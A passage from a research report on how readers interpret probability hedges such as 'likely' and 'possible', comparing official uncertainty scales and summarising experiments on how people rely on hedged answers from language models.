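| Deafness | 60% | 67% | 55% | 74% |

Within each of the last two columns, it made little difference whether the condition was deafness or insomnia. The overall 8-point gap arises because far more people took the hedge as tact when the news was worse. If only 17% had taken it as tact for deafness, the average for deafness would have been about 58%, almost the same as for insomnia. The 295 people who took the hedge as doubt in both cases showed no severity bias (57% and 56%).

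This is good evidence for the politeness account, though it leaves some doubt about cause and effect. Participants gave their probabilities first, so some may have chosen "tactful" to explain a high number. The experiment also covered only "possibly", and Bonnefon and Villejoubert expected fewer people to interpret "probable" as tactful.

Readers who suspect that a hedge is softening bad news are partly right when the speaker is human. In *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, Sirota and Juanchich (2015) asked 132 Americans to warn a friend of a 50% risk, either that a second-hand car would break down or that the friend's stocks would lose value. The speakers picked a phrase from a list and explained their choice. About 42% of the reasons were tact or avoiding blame. Among speakers who only meant to convey the probability, 6% chose a phrase below an even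 chance for the stocks and 14% for the car. Among those trying to be tactful, the figures were 26% for the stocks and 51% for the car.

The result was different when people wrote freely. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty*, people playing a health specialist wrote a letter about a diagnosis to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients were longer and contained more words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", but no more hedges such as "possibly" or "maybe". A model could likewise express sympathy in one phrase and the probability in another. The study counted what people wrote, not how readers interpreted it, so it doesn't show whether readers would then stop taking the hedge as tact.

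### Direction

"There is a small chance that the treatment will work" and "It is doubtful that the treatment will work" might both describe a 20% chance, but the first draws attention to success and the second to failure. Teigen calls this property directionality. A simple test is to ask people to continue the sentence after "because". People complete "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. They complete "It is not quite certain that oil prices will go up, because..." with reasons against one.

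Whether a hedge draws attention to an event happening or to it not happening is separate from how high a probability the hedge conveys. Teigen told people about two forecasters, one of whom said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20 and the other that it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds thought the forecaster who said "not quite certain" had the higher probability in mind. But when a different group learned that oil had reached $20, two-thirds of them said the forecaster who said "possible" had been more right.

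Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments measuring what probability readers infer from a hedge and whether it directs them to reasons for or against the event. In the first, readers took "unlikely" to mean 19% on average and "a small possibility" to mean 15%, which was not a statistically significant difference. But when asked why a flood forecast might describe an area this way, 91% of those who saw "unlikely" chose a reason against a flood, compared with 21% of those who saw "a small possibility". When asked about a scientist at a round-table discussion who called a temperature rise "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with colleagues, compared with 22% when the scientist said "a small possibility".

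People may act differently on two hedges that convey similar probabilities, even though calibration scoring treats them as almost identical. Teigen reports that people would try a treatment with "some possibility" of helping but not one whose benefit was "somewhat uncertain". Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". But in their own fifth experiment, with 802 people, the wording of a warming forecast made no detectable difference to readers' concern.

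A hedge's direction also affects how readers interpret it when it is repeated. In *Combining verbal forecasts*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) gave people a stock forecast from one analyst and then the same forecast from a second. People's estimates rose when both analysts said "a chance" and fell when both said "not completely certain", although "not completely certain" conveyed a higher probability on its own. Repeating a numeric forecast also raised estimates, even at 30–40%. The effect might be weaker when an assistant repeats its own hedge, because the hedge comes from only one source.

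People choose a hedge's direction to fit what the listener expects. According to Teigen and colleagues, people more often call a 30% chance of rain "unlikely" when it has fallen from 50%, and "a small chance" when it has risen from 10%. The choice matters most for improbable dangers. If a drug combination has a 15% chance of causing serious harm, "a small chance" draws attention to the harm, while "unlikely" makes it easier to dismiss.

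Readers also disagree more about which number a negative phrase conveys. The table compares the spread of their answers in the two sets of experiments, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Experiment | Positive phrase | Negative phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Teigen and colleagues | "rather likely": 68% (13) | "rather unlikely": 27% (19) |
| Teigen and colleagues | "a chance": 42% (16) | "not completely certain": 52% (21) |
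| Juanchich and colleagues, first | "a small possibility": 15% (9) | "unlikely": 19% (13) |
| Juanchich and colleagues, second | "a small possibility": 19% (15) | "unlikely": 24% (17) |

The negative phrase has the wider spread in every row. For the first pair, disagreement between readers adds about 0.034 to the Brier score for "rather unlikely" and 0.016 for "rather likely". In *Never Say 'Not'*, Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) similarly found that negative wording made people's judgments worse. They reanalysed an experiment in which members of the public gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought a climate report intended. "A small possibility" still may not be a safe replacement for "unlikely", since "possibility" is unstable when used with other adjectives.

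### Amounts instead of yes-or-no claims

A lexicon entry for "likely" assumes a claim that is either true or false. Many answers contain a quantity instead, and people seem to call a quantity likely when it is typical. Teigen describes a study in which people saw a chart of projected costs for a highway, with the probability of each range. The range from 100 to 110 million dollars had a 16% chance, and 79% of people called a cost in that range likely. Few said the same of the high or low end of the chart, although each end also had a 16% chance in total.

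People tend to use "can" and "possible" for extreme values. When shown how long a sample of batteries had lasted, people completed "the battery can last for ... hours" with values near the top of the range, which few batteries reached. Many use "unlikely" for values beyond the range. In the first experiment by Juanchich and colleagues, 61% of readers completed an "unlikely" forecast with a sea-level rise outside the projected range, compared with 23% for "a small possibility".

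When a model hedges a range of dates, prices or doses, readers may not take the hedge as the probability that the true value falls inside the range. If a model writes that a repair "will likely cost $400 to $450", a reader may think that this is the most typical range but that a different bill is quite possible. Scoring the sentence as a 73% forecast would then misrepresent what the reader understood. A trainer can avoid the problem by turning the amount into a yes-or-no claim, such as "the repair will probably cost less than $500", or by asking test readers how often they expect the bill to fall inside the range.

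### From a threshold to a listener's reasoning

Some linguistic theories give each probability word a threshold. "Likely" is true of any claim whose probability is above, say, 50%, and "possible" is true of any claim whose probability is above zero. Under these theories, "possible" is true of a claim that is 95% probable, but listeners usually take it to mean a lower probability because they assume the speaker would have used a stronger word if one applied.

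Rational speech act models turn that reasoning into arithmetic. Write $p$ for a probability, $w$ for a word, $\theta_w$ for its threshold and $P(p)$ for how common the listener thinks each probability is. The bracket below equals 1 when the word is true and 0 when it is false:

$$L_0(p\mid w)\propto P(p)\,[\,p>\theta_w\,] \qquad S(w\mid p)\propto L_0(p\mid w) \qquad L_1(p\mid w)\propto P(p)\,S(w\mid p)$$

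The literal listener $L_0$ hears a word and only rules out the probabilities for which it is false. The speaker $S$ prefers words that would lead $L_0$ to the right probability. The listener $L_1$ hears a word and infers which probabilities would have made $S$ choose it.

Take three words, "possible", "likely" and "almost certain", with thresholds of 0%, 50% and 90%, and three probabilities, 30%, 70% and 95%, which the listener at first considers equally common. "Possible" is true of all three probabilities, so the literal listener gives each of them one-third. "Likely" is true of two, which get one-half each, and "almost certain" is true only of 95%. A speaker with a 70% claim then weighs "possible" at 1/3 against "likely" at 1/2, and so chooses "likely" 60% of the time. The full set of choices is:

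| Speaker's probability | Says "possible" | Says "likely" | Says "almost certain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 95% | 18% | 27% | 55% |

Each column shows how the reasoning listener interprets a word. Someone who says "likely" could have 70% or 95% in mind, with odds of 60 to 27, so the average is 78%. The next table gives the average each listener infers. The listener in the third column thinks the three probabilities occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while the speaker's habits stay the same. The listener in the last column expects a tactful speaker who says "possible" half the time, whatever the probability.

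| Word | Literal listener | Reasoning listener | Low probabilities more common | Tact expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "possible" | 65% | 48% | 38% | 59% |
| "likely" | 83% | 78% | 73% | 78% |
| "almost certain" | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The same three definitions thus produce both a base-rate effect and a politeness effect. What a hedge conveys also depends on which other hedges the speaker uses. A speaker who never uses "almost certain" must use another hedge for a 95% claim, and the probability conveyed by "likely" rises from 78% to 83%. Training a model to drop or add one hedge could therefore change how attentive readers interpret the others.

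Real thresholds are rarely so definite. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes how Lassiter and Goodman handled "heavy", which is true when a weight exceeds a threshold that the listener must infer from context. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) uses the same device for general statements such as "John runs". If a word's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a claim with probability $p$ has a chance $p$ of passing it. If the listener also considered all values of $p$ equally likely beforehand, their belief in each value after hearing the word is proportional to $p$, and the average value is two-thirds. The result is a gradual curve like those psychologists measure, although each possible threshold is sharp.

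The listener in these models cares only about the probability, so a basic version cannot distinguish "a small chance" from "doubtful" if both fit the same numbers. The models also show that a reading can vary with context without being a misunderstanding, because speaker and listener may be adjusting in the same way. Collins and Hahn (2018), in *Communicating and reasoning with verbal probability expressions*, question the strength of the evidence that people who use these words misunderstand each other. This is less reassuring for a language model, because its choice of words may not follow the habits its readers assume.

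### Other languages and other kinds of English

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability phrases by numeric ranges and publishes its reports in six languages. English speakers already often interpret the phrases differently from what the panel intended, and *Lost in Translation?* argues that translation adds further variation. This is compatible with Mosteller and Youtz's finding that translation changes average meanings only mildly, since a mild shift in the average can still move a phrase from one defined range into another.

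The French experiment on deafness and insomnia illustrates how hard it is to isolate the effect of language. People who interpreted "possibly" as expressing doubt gave it a best-fitting probability of 55% to 57%, well above the averages of 42% to 43% that reviews report for "possible". The word, the medical setting and the measurement method differ as well as the language. Determining how much of the gap is due to French would require a study that keeps the sentences and the method constant.

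Languages also express uncertainty in different ways. Turkish can mark hearsay or inference with a verb ending, where English needs a separate word such as "apparently", so a word-for-word translation table has no entry for it. Within English, "quite" often means "fairly" to British readers and "very" to Americans. Sirota and Juanchich's American participants ranked "quite probable" above "probable", an order that a British reader might reverse. A developer who wants readers in several languages to interpret hedges correctly has to collect interpretations in each language and record which variety of English the readers use.

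### What a training example must record

A record that only pairs a hedge with a number omits most of what changed readers' interpretations in these experiments. The table shows a fuller record for an invented answer to a patient, "I'm afraid it's possible that this medicine will affect your hearing."

| Feature | Entry for this example |
|---|---|
| Full sentence, and which claim each hedge covers | "possible" covers the effect on hearing |
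| Type of hedge, and any others on the same claim | adjective; no others |
| Direction and negation | toward the event; no negation |
| Kind of claim | yes or no; no amount |
| Base rate that readers assume | 5%, from a separate group asked without seeing the answer |
| Severity, and whether the news concerns the reader | serious; concerns the reader |
| Signs of tact | "I'm afraid" |
| Other hedges the model uses | "unlikely", "likely", "almost certain" |
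| Language and variety | British English |
| Readers' responses | each person's number, and whether they would take the medicine |

The base rate has to come from people who have not seen the answer, because the hedge would otherwise influence it. Each reader's responses should be kept separate, since an average would hide a split between readers who took the hedge as doubt and those who took it as tact. A developer can't collect readings for every sentence a model might write, but can vary one feature at a time in a smaller set of sentences and measure how much each feature changes readers' responses.

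## Choosing between free wording, a fixed scale and numbers

A developer who wants readers to decode a model's hedges correctly can define each hedge as a range of probabilities and expect readers to learn the scale. Alternatively, the developer can train the model to match how readers already interpret hedges, so that it uses each word only for claims that are true about as often as readers assume. The model can also state a percentage, which leaves readers much less to decode.

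### Three scales in use

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists chose fixed scales. The US scale appears in ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that applies to all the agencies under it. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, whose current ranges come from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the climate panel's scale, which the panel kept for its sixth report.

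| ICD 203 (US) | Probability Yardstick (UK) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
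| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

ICD 203 also allows a second set of terms, such as "improbable" and "highly probable", for the same ranges. It strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets in one product.

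The US ranges meet end to end. The British ones leave gaps, so there is no term for a probability of exactly 50% or 77%. The IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" covers everything from 66% up, including claims that are also "very likely". A model could call every such claim "likely" without breaking the rules, and readers couldn't tell a 70% claim from a 99% one. A developer who trains on this scale should add a rule that the model must use the strongest term that applies, which narrows "likely" to between 66% and 90%.

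The scales also differ from one another, and from the public, in the probabilities they assign to ordinary words. The next table compares the middle of each official range with the average answers in Kucharski's 2026 quiz.

| Word | Quiz average | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 32.5% | 30% | 16.5% |
| Likely | 73% | 67.5% | 65% | 83% |

The UK government says its terms match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible. The range for "highly likely" centres on 85%, which was also the quiz average, but the middle of the range for "unlikely" is 11 points above the quiz average. Under ICD 203, a model could correctly describe a 40% risk as "unlikely" and leave a typical member of the public thinking the risk is 20%.

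### Likelihood and confidence in the analysis

All three bodies separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the analysis. Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, while analytic confidence describes how solid the grounds for that estimate are. Analytic confidence therefore differs from a model's intrinsic confidence, which is itself a probability. British analysts rate analytic confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. IPCC authors choose from five grades based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that these grades "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

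American intelligence estimates used to include confidence language without explaining it. National Intelligence University cites the flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes as an example. In 2004, Congress required evaluations of whether intelligence products expressed uncertainty properly. The 2007 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 then required analysts to state their level of confidence and the basis for it. The current directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack".

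A model can give two events the same likelihood based on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose it gives one event a 70% chance because it happened in 700 of 1,000 similar cases, and another a 70% chance because it happened in 7 of 10. If each group gains three more cases in which the event didn't happen, the first estimate barely moves, to 69.8%, but the second falls to 54%. A reader with time to investigate should look into the second event.

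Suppose a model gives two events a 70% probability but has thinner evidence for the second. If it merges likelihood and analytic confidence into one hedge, it writes "likely" for both, and the reader can't tell which estimate might change. Training with a proper scoring rule alone won't teach the model to separate the two, because the rule scores only the probability. The model might also let the thin evidence weaken its wording and write "possibly" about the second event. Many readers would infer a probability well below 70%, without knowing whether the event is improbable or the model is badly informed.

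The American rule suggests fixing this by giving the probability in one sentence and its basis in the next: "The court will probably dismiss the case. I found only one report of the hearing, on a local blog." The probability should already allow for the weak evidence, so that a developer can score it against the outcome. The developer can test the second sentence separately by letting the model search for more information and revise its estimate. If the model judges evidence well, its probabilities should change more, on average, when it has called the evidence thin than when it hasn't.

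### Whether readers follow a scale

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's wording on 25 samples of laypeople in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Readers took the statements to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numeric range to the sentence brought their answers closer to the IPCC's definitions, helped them tell the terms apart, and made answers in different languages more alike. These patterns were very stable across the samples.

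Wintle and colleagues tested ICD 203 with their 924 participants and varied where readers could find the ranges. Some saw them in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click to open the full table or hover over the word to see its range, and a control group had no ranges. With brackets, readers' interpretations matched the directive 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% in the control group. Neither the clickable table nor the hover text substantially improved agreement with the directive.

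These results count against defining a model's hedges on a help page. About a third of interpretations fell outside the intended range even when it was printed beside the word. The correct interpretations came partly from reading the number on the screen, so they are weak evidence that anyone learned the word's official meaning. Neither experiment followed readers over months of use, when they might learn a scale from a model that applies it consistently.

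Professionals can be trained to use a scale, and the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* also require British analysts to explain any probability wording from outside theirs. But an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American site that covers intelligence, argues that analysts seldom use ICD 203 because seven levels are too cumbersome for an email or a phone call. The writer recalls debates over "likely" and "very likely", and says the customer only needed to know that something was "likely, and more than probable", though ICD 203 gives "likely" and "probable" the same range. One person's view is weak evidence about how often analysts use the scale, but the remark shows that someone who knows a scale well can still rank its words in their own way.

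If the model uses words the way readers already interpret them, readers don't have to be taught new meanings. Wintle and colleagues drew their boundaries between phrases for this purpose. For a general audience, the model would stop using "unlikely" for claims that are 40% likely and keep it for those nearer 20%. Readers would still disagree with one another about what the words mean, and no word reliably conveys a probability between about 20% and 50%.

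### The case for numbers alone

If readers understand a hedge mainly because of the numerical range printed beside it, the word itself may be unnecessary. Intelligence agencies have considered this before. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimentally putting percentages on the judgments in two of its main product lines.

Disagreement between readers adds about 0.011 to the Brier score for "likely". Using one word for claims with different probabilities adds more. If the claims that a model calls "likely" are spread evenly across a band of width $w$, and readers on average infer the middle of the band, this adds $w^2/12$, or about 0.005 for a band from 60% to 85%. A percentage rounded to the nearest 5 points adds only 0.0002 if readers take it at face value. Replacing "likely" with such a percentage would therefore improve the score by about 0.016, close to the 0.014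 improvement from replacing a single hedge with three in the earlier example of 200 answers. The improvement would be smaller for "almost certain", because readers agree more closely on what it means.

If accuracy is the only criterion, the case for numbers is strong, because readers disagree most about what a hedging word means, and a number removes that disagreement. Readers still don't take every percentage at face value. Windschitl and Weber found that context changed how certain people felt about a numeric forecast.

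### False precision, percentages and style

The usual objection to percentages is that they suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The UK government says it prefers words for this reason, since most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a probability range or a full distribution to verbal terms when the information is sufficient to give one.

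When a model's answers can be scored, the dispute is partly empirical. A percentage can be well calibrated even when it rests on messy evidence, and the developer can check whether claims the model marks 72% are true more often than claims it marks 68%. If they aren't, rounding to the nearest 10 points removes the false precision and adds less than 0.001 to the Brier score. The rounded percentage is still much more precise than a word. The objection is stronger when nobody has checked the model's percentages, because "90%" probably gives readers less reason for caution than "very likely" does.

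Percentages can also confuse people. The IPCC guidance notes that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and recommends giving both figures. Words have the same problem, because "a small chance" draws attention to the event happening and "unlikely" to it not happening. Readers can also misunderstand what a percentage is a percentage of. They could take "a 30% chance of rain" to mean rain over 30% of the region or for 30% of the day. Finally, readers may take 50% to mean that the writer doesn't know, and the IPCC forbids its authors to use "about as likely as not" in that sense.

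A bare label such as "confidence: 70%" is especially unclear because users disagree about what the figure measures. "There is about a 70% chance that this part fits your car" is better because it attaches the number to a claim the reader can check. More careful phrasing is therefore the better remedy for much of the trouble with percentages, since switching to "likely" would only replace one ambiguity with another.

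The last reply is that people overwhelmingly prefer to express uncertainty in words, which feel more natural to them. Ulmer and colleagues also argue that verbal confidence suits an interface built on language. This matters in long answers, because a page about a medieval king might contain 20 uncertain claims, and 20 percentages would make it tiresome to read. But most of those claims have no effect on what the reader does next, so the model can hedge them in words and use numbers for the few that do.

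### Word and number together

A model can also combine a word with a number, as in "likely (about 70%)". The word gives a quick impression and lets the model emphasize either that something might happen or that it might not. For example, "a small chance (about 15%)" suits a danger that the reader shouldn't dismiss. The number reduces disagreement among readers about how probable the claim is.

The experiments on the IPCC and ICD 203 support this format, although their brackets mostly contained an official range, whereas "about 70%" is the model's own estimate for a particular claim. A single figure is more informative than a 25-point range such as "55–80%", but it may look more precise than it is. A developer could test which version leads readers to better estimates.

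A hedge's word and number have to agree. "Unlikely (about 40%)" satisfies ICD 203, but most of the public would think the two parts conflict and might believe either one. The developer should choose the word based on how readers interpret it and, where no single word fits, use a longer phrase such as "less likely than not (about 40%)".

Pairing a verbal hedge with a number is convenient for training, since a program can extract the number and score it without modelling a reader. But if the reward depends only on the number, the model can write "likely" next to 45% or 98% without penalty. The reward should penalize such mismatches. Tests should also include some answers with the number removed, because readers who skim an answer or repeat it to someone else may keep only the word.

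### What developers ask of their models

In the honesty section of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and to avoid "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". These two requirements correspond to factual and faithful calibration. But what a phrase conveys depends on who reads it, so developers can check the second requirement only by measuring how readers interpret the phrase.

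The same section treats deliberately vague answers, given to placate people or avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty. A model that writes "it's possible" about everything to avoid controversy would break this rule. The clause on calibration leaves open whether Claude should express its confidence in words or numbers. Anthropic says the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, so it matters for training as well as for public relations, though Anthropic acknowledges that the behaviour may not always match the document.

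OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company rewrote on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as "being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about". A revision in August had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

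The October 2025 version gave much more specific instructions. OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them. For a leading guess with a decent chance of being wrong, it suggested "I think", "I believe" and "It might be". These phrases sound natural, but the surveys suggest that "might" and "believe" don't convey a particular probability well.

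That version also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge, because different penalties can fit the same ranking. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a confident right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right answer, 0 for no answer and −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer. If a confident wrong answer loses 0.7 points, the model scores best by dropping its hedge once it is more than 50% sure. If it loses 2 points, the model should keep the hedge until it is 88% sure.

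Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October 2026 text similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. But the new version leaves out much of the earlier detailed style guidance, so developers shouldn't treat the 2025 advice against percentages as OpenAI's current policy.

### Choosing by audience and stakes

One piece of the 2025 advice gives a good starting point, which is to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. The same test can decide between a word and a number. Suppose that checking an answer costs $c$ and always catches an error, while relying on a wrong answer costs $L$. A reader who thinks the answer is right with probability $p$ should check it when:

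$$(1-p)\,L > c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p < 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

A number is most useful when the threshold for checking an answer lies inside the range of probabilities that readers attach to the hedge. Most people who see "likely" infer between 60% and 85%. If checking takes 5 minutes and a mistake wastes 20, the reader should check any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right, and readers will split over what to do because they interpret the word differently. If a mistake wastes 10 minutes, the threshold is 50%, so nearly all of them will rely on the answer and a number would change little. If a mistake wastes 500 minutes, the threshold is 99% and nearly all of them will check.

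High stakes therefore don't always call for a number next to "likely", but they do make words at the ends of the scale less adequate. With a threshold of 99%, it matters a great deal whether "almost certain" means 95% or 99.9%, and readers can't tell which. A model usually doesn't know its user's costs either, so it needs a simpler rule:

| Situation | What the model should write |
|---|---|
| General reader, little depends on the claim | A word that readers already interpret correctly |
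| General reader, the claim affects health, money or legal rights | Word and number, with the basis in the next sentence |
| Small chance of serious harm | A number, such as "about 1 in 1,000" |
| Professional reader whose field has a scale | The field's term, with its range in brackets |
| Reader who asks for a probability | A number, rounded to what the model's record supports |

The fourth row means that a model may need to use the same word in two senses. "Unlikely" can cover a 40% chance in an assessment for an American analyst, but it should not in an answer to a parent's question about a fever. Training examples should therefore state who the reader is and which scale applies. If the model can't tell who is reading and the claim could affect a decision, "likely (about 70%)" is the safer default, because a reader who doesn't need the number can skip it.

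## How people read hedged answers from language models

Most of the studies described so far used hedges from people or from no particular speaker. Several experiments have tested how people respond to answers from language models, but none used a model trained to choose hedges based on how readers interpret them.

The experiments measure different outcomes, which are easy to confuse because researchers often call all of them "trust" or "reliance". In some, participants estimate how likely an answer is to be right, and researchers can compare this perceived probability with how often the answers are right. In others, participants rate their trust in the system, for example from "not at all" to "very much". These ratings can't show whether readers are calibrated, because no rating is the correct one. Other experiments record whether participants accept an answer or check it, which also depends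 on how much a mistake would harm them.

### An answer with no hedge

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people in the United States to play a trivia game with an AI agent. Each person saw 106 questions about hard-to-remember capital cities, with only the opening words of the agent's replies, and chose either to rely on each answer or to look it up later. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, such as "I'm certain it's", and also when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

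Readers therefore take a missing hedge as a sign of confidence. But nobody could win or lose points in this version of the game, so the 90% is not a probability. Someone who thought each of Marvin's plain answers had a 60% chance of being right might still have relied on every one.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) used a similar game with bilingual players in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. The players relied on plain openings even more than on openings that claimed certainty. This fits Teigen's observation that adding a claim of certainty can make a statement less believable.

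In the first experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the answer options or, for short answers, to the statement that its answer was true. The rows for matched wording come from a second experiment, described below.

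| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o mini, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (ECE)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (AUROC)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
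| Readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Readers who saw ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence distinguished the two fairly well. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than other readers.

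### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at each of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long answers had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The shortest answers gave no reasons, only a statement like "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Each of the 179 participants saw a mixture of all nine combinations.

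People's estimates followed the stated level of confidence for all three models. They also rose with length, and were lowest for bare statements, higher for short explanations, and highest for long ones. The extra text didn't help people spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

A hedge lexicon built from single sentences may therefore give values that are too low for long answers, since readers infer more confidence from "somewhat sure" when it opens a full paragraph. A developer who collects readers' interpretations should record each answer's length along with the features listed earlier.

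### Matching the words to the model's confidence

In the table's rows for matched wording, answers sound sure only if the model's confidence is high. Both measures improved for all three models. With GPT-4o mini, readers' confidence was even better calibrated than the model's, though still worse at discrimination.

Steyvers and colleagues simulated this system, which no participant used, by keeping only the ratings in which the version a person happened to see matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when its confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that. They chose these cutoffs because they gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the method look better than it would on new data. But when they averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' ECE was 0.203 and their AUROC was 0.649,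 still an improvement on ordinary explanations.

The explanations differed in their reasoning as well as their hedges. When GPT-3.5 was prompted to explain its uncertainty about a physics question, one version of its explanation gave reasons against its own correct answer and ended by naming a wrong option. Such a text gives readers reasons for doubt besides the hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations in a more confident or less confident tone, which kept more of the original reasoning. The improvement was similar, so the wording probably accounts for much of it.

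Matched wording improved people's estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers, because a reader who correctly doubts the model's answer still has to find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

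### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 participants yes-or-no medical questions that the researchers expected to be too hard to answer unaided. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, with links to sources they could check. One of these groups saw answers without hedges, another saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", and the third saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but...". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

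Compared with people who saw no hedges, those who saw first-person hedges had less confidence in the system's answers, agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects in the same direction, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two phrasings differ in effect, which would take a direct comparison. A difference would be unsurprising, though, because "I'm not sure" expresses the system's own doubt, while "It's not clear" can mean that medicine has no settled answer.

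Hedges placed at random can make people more accurate, probably because a hedge prompts them to check the answer. Checking usually confirms a right answer and can expose a wrong one. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues traced the improvement to people following fewer of the system's wrong answers, though people still followed some. The improvement is weak evidence that people interpreted the hedges correctly, since a general warning to check everything might have had the same effect.

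### Putting the hedge on the right answers

An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) kept the hedge's wording constant and varied which answers included it. It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person, the Helper, sees a target pattern, and GPT-4.1, the Worker, sees 24 easily confused pieces. The Helper describes a piece ("the pink spiral piece"), and the Worker places one and reports back. The Helper can't see the board and so may not notice a mistake.

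The researchers showed these recordings to 210 adults in Britain, who took the Helper's point of view. For each message from the Worker, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident it sounded and how likely it was that the Worker had placed the right piece. They also chose whether to proceed, undo the move, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

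| Version | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Generic | The Worker's original message |
| Described | The original message and an exact description of the piece placed |
| Hedged | The described message, with a hedge on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones |
| Self-hedged | The described message, with the same hedge wherever GPT-4.1's own uncertainty was high |
| Visible board | The original message and a view of the board |

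The model did not write the hedges in either hedged version. The researchers inserted them, using the answer key for "Hedged" and an estimate of the model's uncertainty for "Self-hedged". To get that estimate, they asked GPT-4.1 in a separate request to assign a probability $p_i$ to each of the 24 pieces, and computed the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i \ln p_i$$

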